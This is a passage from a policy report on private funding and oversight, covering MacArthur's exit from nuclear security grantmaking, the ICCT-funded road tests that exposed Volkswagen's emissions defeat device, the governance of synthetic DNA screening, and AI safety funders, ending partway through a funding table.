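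Her assumption about Longview was too optimistic. *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy* had mentioned grants "potentially totalling up to $10 million initially", not $10 million every year. At that point Longview had committed only one grant, of $1.6 million. By December 2022 it had withdrawn the figure and was looking for new funders itself. The mistake was easy to make, but a field that is losing a third of its money should not rely on funding that a new donor has not committed.

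Women's Action for New Directions, which dated from the 1980s, shut down. Global Zero merged with another group, Beyond the Bomb, and received one of MacArthur's closing grants, but later suspended its operations after a year of what it called "financial uncertainty and stress". MacArthur's exit was probably not the only cause, since Global Zero had begun planning its reorganisation in 2020, before it knew about the exit. Other grantees coped better. Tierney said in 2024 that his organisation was "very stable", and several leaders told Inside Philanthropy that MacArthur had not supplied enough of their budgets for its exit to threaten their survival.

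Nobody seems to have counted how many experts left, so Toma's prediction about staff is hard to check. A few grantees told the evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. MacArthur had spent $5.5 million to bring in new people while withdrawing money that might later have paid their salaries.

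New donors have since replaced part of the loss. In April 2025 Carnegie, Longview, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor formed a consortium with up to $10.2 million to give, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025). Persbo and Seyle, who both work for PAX sapiens, hope the consortium will attract more donors by letting them share the work of assessing proposals while each decides what to fund.

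The consortium received nearly 500 applications in its first call and gave 12 of them a total of $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the value of the promising proposals at over $68 million, so the consortium could fund only about 8 percent of that amount.

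On the same day in January 2026, Carnegie announced $8.2 million in nuclear grants, including about $3 million through the consortium. With that $3 million counted once, the two announcements total about $10.7 million, less than MacArthur used to give in an average year. The field's total is higher, because the announcements do not include everything these donors give. Carnegie is now the largest private funder, but its *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) records only about $180 million in nuclear grants since 1983, a third of what MacArthur gave over a similar period.

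The New START treaty, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. Longview Philanthropy reports that no successor is under negotiation. The US government has also been losing experts. In 2025 the Arms Control Association's *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat* warned that layoffs and a planned reorganisation of the State Department would weaken its ability to handle arms control. MacArthur is not to blame for the end of the treaty, because its own evaluators had found that grantees had little influence on the leaders who make such decisions, but there are now fewer independent experts to propose a replacement.

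### Should MacArthur have stayed?

Palfrey argued that a foundation that never ends a programme cannot respond to new problems or support new people. This is right as a general principle, and the nuclear field had few recent successes to justify an exception. Joseph Cirincione, a veteran arms control advocate who wants the field to survive, counts only three campaigns this century that significantly affected nuclear policy: those for New START, the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. New START has expired, President Trump abandoned the Iran agreement in 2018, and most nuclear-armed states have ignored or attacked the ban. Cirincione asks why donors would give money to groups that cannot show any effect.

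Toma thought the field needed much more money, but also warned that donors can keep weak organisations on "philanthropic life-support", giving them enough to survive but too little to do their work well. Donors sometimes do this out of loyalty or pride. Some closures may therefore have been overdue.

Other foundations had already withdrawn. The number of foundations making grants in international security fell from 75 in 1984 to 25 in 1994, according to Persbo and Seyle. The Hewlett Foundation ran a nuclear programme for seven years and made its last grants in 2014 (ORS Impact, *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative*, 2015). Each departure made the remaining donors more important, so MacArthur's decision did more damage than it would have in 1984.

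One argument for staying is that progress in nuclear policy is slow and hard to predict. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, told Inside Philanthropy that people had been trying to end the production of bomb material since the 1960s, so it was unrealistic to expect a breakthrough within five or ten years. MacArthur's own history supports this argument. The Brookings research it began funding in 1989 became useful two years later, when Congress passed the Nunn–Lugar Act. In 1989, nobody could have shown how the research would lead to that law. Krepon, in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, credits foundations with maintaining the community of experts who had ideas ready when they were needed.

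This argument could justify funding almost anything indefinitely, because the work might always become useful next year. It is stronger for nuclear weapons than for most subjects, since a war could kill millions of people and the risk was rising when MacArthur left. Russia invaded Ukraine a year after grantees got the email, and threatened to use nuclear weapons while the closing grants were still running. MacArthur judged the expertise it funded by progress towards a treaty on a fixed date, but a donor that pays for expertise as a kind of insurance should judge it by whether the experts are good and whether officials consult them in a crisis.

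Governments were also unlikely to take over the funding. Toma compared the $42 million she expected from private donors with the $63.4 billion a year the US government was spending on nuclear weapons, about 1,500 times as much, and argued that somebody had to act as a check on it. Some governments do pay for independent research, and Persbo and Seyle report that many organisations turned to them after earlier foundations left, but that this money also shrank. A government is even less likely to fund a campaign against its own weapons programme. Donors usually hope to hand their work to the state, but this work can last only if other private donors take it on. Any field with a few dominant donors, as AI safety has, is vulnerable in the same way.

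The evaluation gave MacArthur good reason to give up its 2030 goal, but not to leave a field where it was paying for a third or more of the work. If it was determined to leave, it could have made more of the $30 million conditional on matching grants, as NTI did with its offer for the fuel bank. That would have shown early whether other donors were willing to replace it, although small groups without wealthy contacts might have missed out on funding.

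## Diesel cars: a privately paid test with a regulator behind it

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group funded mainly by foundations, paid West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of diesel cars on the road. Two government agencies already had the legal power to act on the results. The project was much smaller than MacArthur's nuclear grantmaking, which produced evidence and proposals that governments were free to ignore. The ICCT tested cars that regulators had already approved under existing rules, so its money complemented regulation rather than substituting for it.

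### Why the official tests missed the problem

Nitrogen oxides (NOx) are exhaust gases that help form ozone and fine particles, which cause asthma attacks and other lung disease. The American limit for the cars in this case was 0.07 grams of NOx per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre. A manufacturer needed a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a model, and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) enforced the state's own standards.

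Both agencies judged cars by a laboratory test, in which a driver runs the car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments collect the exhaust. Manufacturers tested some used cars the same way, and the EPA itself checked only a few dozen cars a year. Heavy trucks also had to meet limits on the road, but no American rule required this of cars.

Software can easily detect a test that never changes. According to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, Volkswagen's diesel cars monitored the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the emission controls fully on when these matched the official test, and reduced their effect in normal driving. Under American law, this is a defeat device, and a car that has one cannot receive a certificate. The EPA had already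 sued Volkswagen over such devices in 1974, and the company settled for $120,000, according to *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

### Three cars on Californian roads

Researchers in Europe had found that diesel cars emitted far more NOx on the road than the limits allowed. The ICCT wanted to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible, and cars built for the stricter American limit seemed likely to prove the point. It was not looking for cheating. When it asked for proposals in November 2012, the university's engine and emissions centre offered a set of options costing about $193,662, and the ICCT awarded the centre about $69,387.

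The team had planned to work around its campus and in northern Florida, but went to southern California to find suitable cars. There it could also use CARB's certification laboratory. The three cars were a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. Two came from rental agencies and one from a private owner, so the researchers did not need any manufacturer's permission.

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, describe the method. The team fitted a portable analyser to each car's exhaust pipe. It measured the concentration of NOx and the flow of gas, which together give the mass of NOx that the car emits. The team then compared each trip with the legal limit:

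*Deviation ratio* = (grams of NOx ÷ kilometres driven) ÷ 0.043

A ratio of 1 means that the car is exactly at the limit. The table gives the average emissions, with the ratio in brackets.

| Test | Jetta (g/km) | Passat (g/km) | BMW X5 (g/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, highway | 0.614 (14) | 0.344 (8) | 0.048 (1.1) |
| Los Angeles, city | 0.989 (23) | 0.809 (19) | 0.070 (1.6) |
| Hills near Los Angeles | 1.505 (35) | 0.671 (16) | 0.409 (10) |
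| San Diego, city | 1.480 (34) | 0.675 (16) | not tested |
| San Francisco, city | not tested | 0.815 (19) | 0.053 (1.2) |
| Standard test in CARB's laboratory | 0.022 (0.5) | 0.016 (0.4) | not tested |

Both Volkswagens passed easily in the state's laboratory and failed badly on every road route. The road tests should have been easier in one respect, because the engines were already warm, whereas the laboratory test starts cold, when emission controls work poorly. Faulty equipment could not explain the gap either, because the team's portable analyser and CARB's instruments differed by less than 20 percent on NOx when they were run together with the Passat on the rollers.

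The BMW's emissions stayed close to the limit everywhere except in the hills, so real roads and diesel engines could not alone explain the Volkswagens' figures. On a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, the Passat averaged six times the limit but fell below it on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres an hour.

Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating. They suggested innocent reasons for the Passat's emissions, such as a catalyst that was too small, or a car that saved its urea solution, which breaks down NOx, so that owners could refill it less often. They called the cars A, B and C and limited their conclusions to those three. An ordinary reader of the report in May 2014 would not have learned that Volkswagen had a problem.

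### From a workshop to a guilty plea

The researchers presented their data at an emissions workshop on 30 March 2014. Volkswagen learned of the results that month, according to case documents reported in *VW Pleads Guilty to Emissions Scandal* (Gandarilla, 2017). CARB and the EPA began asking questions, and for more than a year the company blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 it announced a voluntary recall. CARB tested the recalled cars and found that the repair had done little good.

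The agencies then made clear that they would not certify Volkswagen's diesel cars for the 2016 model year until the company explained the emissions. On 3 September 2015, Volkswagen admitted to them that the cars contained a defeat device. The table marks which steps required legal power.

| Date | Step | Did it need legal power? |
|---|---|---|
| March–May 2013 | West Virginia University tests the three cars | No |
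| March 2014 | The researchers present their results | No |
| December 2014 | Volkswagen announces a recall | No, but the agencies could have ordered one |
| First half of 2015 | CARB tests recalled cars | No, though it needed a good laboratory |
| Summer 2015 | CARB and the EPA hold back certificates for 2016 cars | Yes |
| 18 September 2015 | The EPA issues a notice of violation, and CARB gives Volkswagen 45 business days to respond | Yes |
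| 2 November 2015 | The agencies issue a second notice, covering larger engines | Yes |
| January 2016 | The Justice Department sues, and CARB rejects Volkswagen's repair plan | Yes |
| June 2016 | Volkswagen agrees to a settlement worth up to $14.7 billion | Yes |
| January–April 2017 | Volkswagen agrees to plead guilty, and courts approve the penalties | Yes |

Volkswagen could answer each new measurement with a new technical excuse and keep selling cars until regulators withheld the certificates for its 2016 diesels. That step was decisive because Volkswagen could not sell those cars in the United States without certificates. The FAA used a similar power when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX 9, but few private tests of AI systems are backed by such a power.

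The first notice of violation covered about 482,000 cars sold since 2008. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* reported that their emissions in normal driving were up to 40 times the limit, and credited the university and the ICCT with raising the questions that led to the investigation. Volkswagen's chief executive resigned within a week.

The 2016 settlement set aside up to $10.03 billion to compensate owners and buy back cars, and another $4.7 billion to reduce pollution and invest in zero-emission vehicles, according to DieselNet's *VW to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle US emission violations*. Volkswagen then agreed to pay a further $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. A grand jury indicted six executives and employees,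 and the company had to accept an outside monitor. One of the three felonies it admitted was obstruction of justice, and private researchers could not have compelled a company that was obstructing federal investigators to give them its internal records.

### What $69,387 bought

The ICCT paid for a comparison that the agencies could have made themselves but had not. The comparison showed them which cars to examine and gave them road data that conflicted with their own laboratory's results. The $4.3 billion in penalties was about 62,000 times the size of the award.

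That ratio makes private testing look better than it is, however. CARB's laboratory and staff did part of the work, and the award probably did not cover all of their costs. CARB and the EPA then spent more than a year investigating. Luck also played a major role, according to Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the university's researchers, who summed up the case as "ICCT initiated, WVU investigated, CARB 'carried the torch'". A donor who paid for 20 similar projects should not expect many of them to find a fraud.

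Europe had similar information but no determined enforcement. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2011 study by the European Commission's own research centre, which found that diesel cars exceeded the European NOx limits by an average of four to seven times on particular road routes. The Commission set up a working group to design a better test. ICCT (2014) then published a larger analysis of 15 diesel cars, covering 97 trips and 6,400 kilometres. Third parties supplied the European data, and all but one of them were stakeholders in the working group, so the people discussing the new rules already had much of the evidence.

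Yet no European authority exposed Volkswagen before the Americans did, although diesels made up more than half of new cars in the European Union and less than 1 percent in the United States. Of the 11 million cars with the software worldwide, about one in twenty was in the United States. The European limits were looser and many manufacturers' cars exceeded them, which made it easier to treat the problem as a weakness of the test instead of a possible crime. But the outcomes also differed in large part because two American agencies were willing to press one company for an explanation and to stop its sales if it did not give one.

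### Who paid the ICCT, and who could check it

The ICCT began as an informal network of experts and officials and became a non-profit in 2005. Its *2015 Annual Report* describes it as "funded primarily by foundations", with some support from government contracts and international bodies. In 2014 it received $10.4 million in grants and contributions, about 95 percent of its income, and $0.6 million from contracts. The twelve funders named for 2015 include the Hewlett and Packard foundations, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund and the ClimateWorks Foundation, and none is a carmaker.

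Some of this money was very flexible. In November 2011 the Hewlett Foundation gave $2 million over two years, a period that included the road tests. The Hewlett Foundation's *International Council on Clean Transportation* (2011) gives the grant's main purpose as securing cleaner fuel and vehicle standards in China, Mexico and Brazil. But the grant was for general support, so unlike the Gates Foundation's earmarked grants to the WHO, it did not tie the organisation to a list of projects. We don't know whose money paid for the Californian tests, but a group that depended entirely on earmarked grants would have found it harder to pay for an unplanned study of three American cars.

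Several features protected the ICCT's independence. It had more than one large funder, published their names, submitted its accounts to outside auditors and hired a university to take the measurements. It was strongly independent of the car industry but less neutral about policy, because its funders and staff wanted stricter vehicle standards. Volkswagen could reasonably have objected that it had an interest in finding dirty cars. But the findings did not depend on trusting the ICCT, because the report set out the method in detail and CARB repeated the measurements with its own staff.

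The regulator's role is also the best answer to the question of accountability. Volkswagen had no say in whether the ICCT tested its cars, but the ICCT could not punish it. The company had many months to offer public officials other explanations, and they could penalize it only with its agreement or through a court. A private body can safely investigate whatever it likes if a public body has to check the findings before anyone suffers for them. The ICCT's funders answered to nobody for choosing this subject over another, as is usual with foundations.

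The private test prompted public action instead of displacing it. Within weeks of the first notice, CARB told all manufacturers that it would use enhanced testing on modern diesel cars, and the EPA warned them that it might add tests to look for defeat devices. CARB (2015) reported in November that it had used a new screening method on two 3-litre models the university had never tested, an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg. That work extended the case to larger engines, and the settlements covered about 590,000 vehicles, according to the EPA.

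The road tests did not need a permanent donor once the agencies had changed their methods. The ICCT has also lasted. Hewlett gave it another $1.5 million in general support in November 2013, before anyone knew what the Californian data would lead to. The ICCT's *Consolidated Financial Report* (2025) records about $23 million in grants for 2024, more than twice the 2014 figure.

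## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order have never needed a certificate to show that they check what they sell and to whom. Some have checked anyway since the 2000s, at first under rules they wrote themselves and later with tools that philanthropists helped pay for. Governments have only recently begun to require these checks by law, and most of the requirements had not taken effect by December 2026.

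### What the companies sell

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units, called nucleotides, whose sequence carries genetic instructions. A scientist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a synthesis company, which makes the molecule and posts it. Researchers use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and gene therapies. A gene-length order typically costs between $70 and $210, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). Staff of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work in this field, wrote the guide for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. They count roughly 200 companies that sell gene-length DNA, a third of them in China and a quarter in the United States. Other companies sell shorter pieces, or benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

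Synthetic DNA made to order could help somebody make a dangerous virus. In 2002 scientists in New York State showed that they could make live poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, without a natural sample. Nobody is known to have built a weapon from synthetic DNA, but the companies that sell it cannot assume that every customer is honest.

Sequence screening compares an order for synthetic DNA with the genes of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and customer screening establishes who the buyer is and whether they have a good reason to want the product. Companies need both, because a vaccine laboratory may have to order part of a dangerous virus. According to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026), national and international guidance agreed by 2025 that companies should verify every customer's identity and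 look harder at anyone who orders a sequence of concern. The paper found that companies were still unsure how much checking was enough.

### What careful companies lose

Sequence screening costs little, because free software can do it. Customer screening costs more, because someone has to check the buyer's publications and employer and consult sanctions lists. IFP cites a study that put the cost at $14.04 per customer for a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI, which was at least as accurate.

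Suppose two companies each sell 100,000 orders a year at $140. Each order costs $126 to make, so each company earns a profit of $14 per order, or $1.4 million a year. Each has 20,000 customers. Company A checks every customer once a year by hand, and company B checks nobody. A therefore spends:

20,000 × $14.04 = $280,800

This cost is a fifth of A's profit. A could instead cover it by adding $2.81 to the price of each order. If a tenth of its customers then moved to B, A would earn $1.26 million and B $1.54 million. Either way, A earns about $280,000 less than B. A would probably also be slower, since its staff have to finish the checks before they ship anything.

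If a law made both companies check orders, both could raise prices by 2 percent without losing customers to each other. AI would cut A's bill to $23,600, which would make its disadvantage much smaller but not remove it. The public gets almost all the benefit of A's checks, but that benefit is small while B sells to anyone. Sentinel Bio's model suggests that screening by a minority of companies achieves very little, and that the gains rise quickly only once more than 50 to 60 percent take part. The exact figures depend on guesses about how criminals behave.

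B can also screen badly, or say that it screens when it does not. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* points out that there is no agreed way to verify such claims, and independent tests have found gaps in the industry's screening.

### Who built the system

Companies started screening DNA orders themselves. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how, after the attacks of 2001, Blue Heron Biotech, one of the first to screen, tried out software that compared orders with a list of dangerous pathogens. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law defined the virus so broadly that companies feared violating it by accident.

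In June 2006 *The Guardian* reported that one of its journalists had bought a small fragment of smallpox DNA. That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium to agree on common practices and to lobby for clear rules before anything went wrong. The consortium worked out with the FBI how companies could report suspicious orders, but it relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

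The companies then disagreed about how careful to be. By 2009 a group of German companies had drafted a code that required a human expert to examine any worrying match. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed an automatic comparison with a fixed list, which was faster and cheaper but less thorough. The journal *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics objected, and the two companies had dropped their proposal by September.

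In November 2009, GeneArt, DNA2.0 and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) with a shared screening protocol, which it updated in 2017, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), an American research network. Members now include companies in the United States, Europe and China. A company that does not want to follow the protocol can choose not to join.

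Philanthropy became involved later, after 2017, when NTI (the foundation that helped pay for the clean-up at Vinca) and the World Economic Forum set out to create a common screening tool so that new companies would not have to develop their own. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva organisation that NTI helped to create, now offers this tool as free, open-source software. SecureDNA offers another screening tool.

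In 2024, philanthropic money also helped to start the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a group of companies, software developers, officials and scientists. Members' dues cover part of its costs. For nearly two decades, companies had asked governments to specify which sequences were dangerous, but no government had done so in enough detail. The consortium has classified more than 1.1 million sequences. Its classifications substitute for an official list, and its supporters hope regulators will adopt them.

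Sentinel Bio also funds Fourth Eon Bio, which uses AI to predict what an unfamiliar sequence might do. Another Sentinel Bio grant supports a system that would let researchers prove their identity once instead of to every supplier. In November 2026 Sentinel Bio hired Tessa Alexanian, who had built the IBBIS tool, to run its DNA programme (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Neither this announcement nor the guide for IFP gives the size of any grant, so we can't compare the cost with that of the Volkswagen tests. But Sentinel Bio's staff say that fewer than 50 people in the world work full-time on DNA screening, which suggests the total cost is modest.

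### From guidance to conditions on federal money

The US government could have acted much earlier. In December 2006 its advisory board on biosecurity recommended mandatory common standards for screening, and wanted federal research money to depend on buying from companies that complied. According to Epstein and colleagues, a working group of federal agencies preferred voluntary guidelines, partly because officials could update them easily and would not have to build a regulator. The health department published its guidelines in 2010. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* calls them the world's first national guidance of this kind. The department revised them in 2023 but kept them voluntary.

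The board's idea about research money returned in April 2024, when the White House issued the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. (Nucleic acids are DNA and its close relative RNA.) Scientists with federal life-science funding would have to buy from companies that stated publicly, or to their customers, that they screened orders. The first stage was due to start on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump ordered his officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, with stronger enforcement.

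The new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening took 18 months and was published on 5 November 2026. It relies much less on companies' own assurances. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test both the software and the suppliers. New benchtop machines must block any job that verified software has not authorised.

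Penalties fall on the buyer. A researcher who uses an unapproved supplier can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the government will publish a list of approved suppliers, and the requirements will apply in full from October 2027.

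Privately funded laboratories may still buy from any supplier. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens receives no federal money. But the condition on federal grants may also change how suppliers screen orders from other customers. A German company told Sentinel Bio's staff that it had started using better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants under the 2024 framework.

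### What is binding, and where

California has gone further than the federal government. Its AB 1864, signed on 30 September 2026, requires companies that make or sell synthetic DNA in the state to follow the 2024 framework and publicly attest that they do. The law also covers benchtop machines and applies whoever the customer is. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026) contains no urgency clause, so the law should take effect on 1 January 2027.

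Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $5,000 per day of violation, or $1.825 million over a year. In the example above, company B saves $280,800 a year by not checking, so it would profit from breaking the law only if it thought its chance of paying the full penalty was below about 15 percent. An earlier version capped the penalty at $1,000 a day, which would have raised that threshold to 77 percent.

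The table's entries for other countries follow *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, October 2026).

| Place | Measure | Whom it covers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding | Issued, with full force from October 2027 |
| California | AB 1864 | Anyone who makes or sells synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the state | Signed, due to take effect in January 2027 |
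| US Congress | S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Companies that sell synthetic DNA | Not passed |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Sellers and users | Voluntary |
| European Union | Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Proposal, with adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Private companies as well as public bodies | Stalled over its rules on genetic modification |
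| China | No national measure | | Some large companies follow the IGSC's protocol |

In early December 2026, none of these places had a law in force requiring every seller of DNA to screen its orders. Some narrower laws did apply. American companies needed authorisation to make smallpox or certain other pathogens, and permission to export some sequences.

The European proposal, which the Commission published on 16 December 2025, has the heaviest penalties. Member states would audit companies according to risk and could fine those that broke the rules up to 5 percent of their worldwide annual revenue.

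Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the first bipartisan bill to require private companies to screen orders. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write the rules. The House counterpart, H.R. 10197, went to committee on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January, and NTI wants the sponsors to combine them in the next Congress. A third bill, H.R. 3029, would only support voluntary standards. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* presents it as a way to strengthen biosecurity "without regulation".

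### The argument over binding rules

Many of the companies that would have to obey binding rules want them. An open letter of June 2026 called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), which helped to organise the letter. The manufacturers' position fits the worked example, because those that already screen would pay little more under a law, and competitors that do not screen would lose their advantage.

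Campaigners also want proof that screening works. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued in its *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that companies' own statements had left dangerous gaps, and called for outside audits and stress tests. The November policy gives NIST much of that work, but California's new law still relies on attestations from companies.

The economic case for mandatory screening is reasonable but uncertain. Sentinel Bio's staff cite an analysis by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe. It estimated that mandatory screening in the UK would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year over 20 years. Those figures imply a cost of about £60 million a year. Companies, the government and researchers would certainly pay that cost, but the gain depends on how often an engineered pandemic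 would otherwise happen, which nobody can estimate well.

Few people openly argue that companies should not screen orders at all. A California Senate committee had received no timely opposition to AB 1864 when it examined the bill in June (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 1864 (Berman)*, 2026). Most objections are about who pays and how quickly the rules arrive. Mehta and Hopkins support mandatory screening but warn that large companies can absorb its costs more easily, so the requirement might protect them from smaller rivals. They also think that requiring independent screening services before there are reliable ways to test them could shrink the market and add paperwork without improving security much.

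*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, describes practical problems that scientists have raised with the November policy. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but expected it to create a lot of work for university biosafety staff. Drew Endy of Stanford said NIST had to do a lot quickly without knowing whether it would have the money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins considered screening necessary but wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural pandemics.

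Binding rules can also go out of date. California's law requires companies to follow the September 2024 version of the federal framework until the legislature changes the law. Supporters had told the committee that the state health department could adopt newer federal guidance, but the final text does not give it that power. Five weeks after the governor signed the law, the White House replaced the framework. From 2027, companies in California will therefore have to follow the old framework, and those with federally funded customers will have to follow the new policy as well.

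### Did private standards lead to law or delay it?

A 2021 California bill would have written the industry's standard into law by requiring companies to join the IGSC or prove that their screening was at least as strong. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting to the way it funded the state's work and questioning whether a patchwork of state and federal rules was the best approach. He did not say that voluntary screening was good enough. A 2022 law requires the California State University to write guidance for buying synthetic DNA and to consider the IGSC's criteria, but it affects only the university's own purchases.

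AB 1864 uses the federal framework instead, and makes every "should" in it mandatory for companies. The industry therefore influenced the law indirectly. Companies had shown that they could check large numbers of orders without stopping legitimate research, and federal officials built on this experience when they wrote the framework.

The main argument that private standards delayed regulation is that federal agencies rejected their advisers' call for mandatory standards in 2007. Companies were already screening orders by then, which probably made voluntary guidelines look adequate. But the agencies' reasons would have applied even if companies had not been screening, and the advisers had warned that scientists disagreed about which sequences to flag. The government did not attach conditions to research money until 17 years later. Industry self-regulation may have caused some of that delay,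 although there is no direct evidence that officials held back because the IGSC existed.

The philanthropic projects cannot have caused the 2007 decision, because they came at least ten years later. They are more likely to have helped the recent change. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* reports that agencies hesitate to enforce screening without an agreed standard, partly because they fear stifling innovation. The donor-backed list of sequences addresses the lack of a standard, and the free tools weaken the objection that small companies cannot afford to comply. Sentinel Bio's staff say openly that such tools make it easier to argue for a mandate.

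Mehta and Hopkins count 3 federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 in the four years from 2022. They attribute the increase to the COVID-19 pandemic, fears about AI and industry support, among other causes, so donors deserve only part of the credit. On balance, private standards laid the groundwork for law, though the industry's early efforts may have made it easier for governments to wait.

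NIST's role will also affect who answers for the standards. Sentinel Bio pays for screening technology, employs the person who built a leading free tool and campaigns for laws that would increase demand for both. It has no shareholders who would profit, but like any foundation it answers only to its own trustees. NIST can test the tools independently and explain to Congress why it put a sequence on the official list, much as CARB checked the Volkswagen results for itself. But NIST's duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding", and a later president could revise the policy. Without that funding, companies will have to keep relying on lists and software that donors and industry pay for.

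## Who pays for AI safety work

AI safety is a much larger field than DNA screening. It covers research, testing and policy work intended to stop advanced AI from causing serious harm. Much of the work outside AI companies and governments depends on private donors. They are likely to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, more than three times as much as in 2025, and about half will probably come from one organisation.

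### Ten years of grants

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Very few philanthropists were thinking seriously about the subject then, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

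At first Coefficient was short of qualified people and clear ideas, so it paid mainly for training and new research centres. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a side project run by some students connected with Stanford University. This became MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. That figure probably overstates the effect of the training, because MATS accepts only 4 to 7 percent of applicants, and many of those it accepts might have entered the field anyway.

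By early 2025, better AI models had made it easier to run useful safety experiments, and Coefficient published a detailed call for proposals. Its spending on technical safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants.

Other donors joined slowly. Longview Philanthropy, which also funds nuclear work, started in 2018 and mostly advises rich people on where to give. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has paid for the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2019. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave about $10 million for AI safety research in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to the field until 2026.

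### The funders in 2026

The amounts in the table are in millions of dollars and come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund, a platform for small grants, describes many of its figures as best guesses. The last column gives the basis for the 2026 amounts.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its planned spending on all catastrophic risks |
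| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target in hiring materials it has since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | The most it plans to give this year |
| Astralis Foundation | not known | 100 | A plan in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Published grant recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its forecast for its first round |
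| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Estimate |
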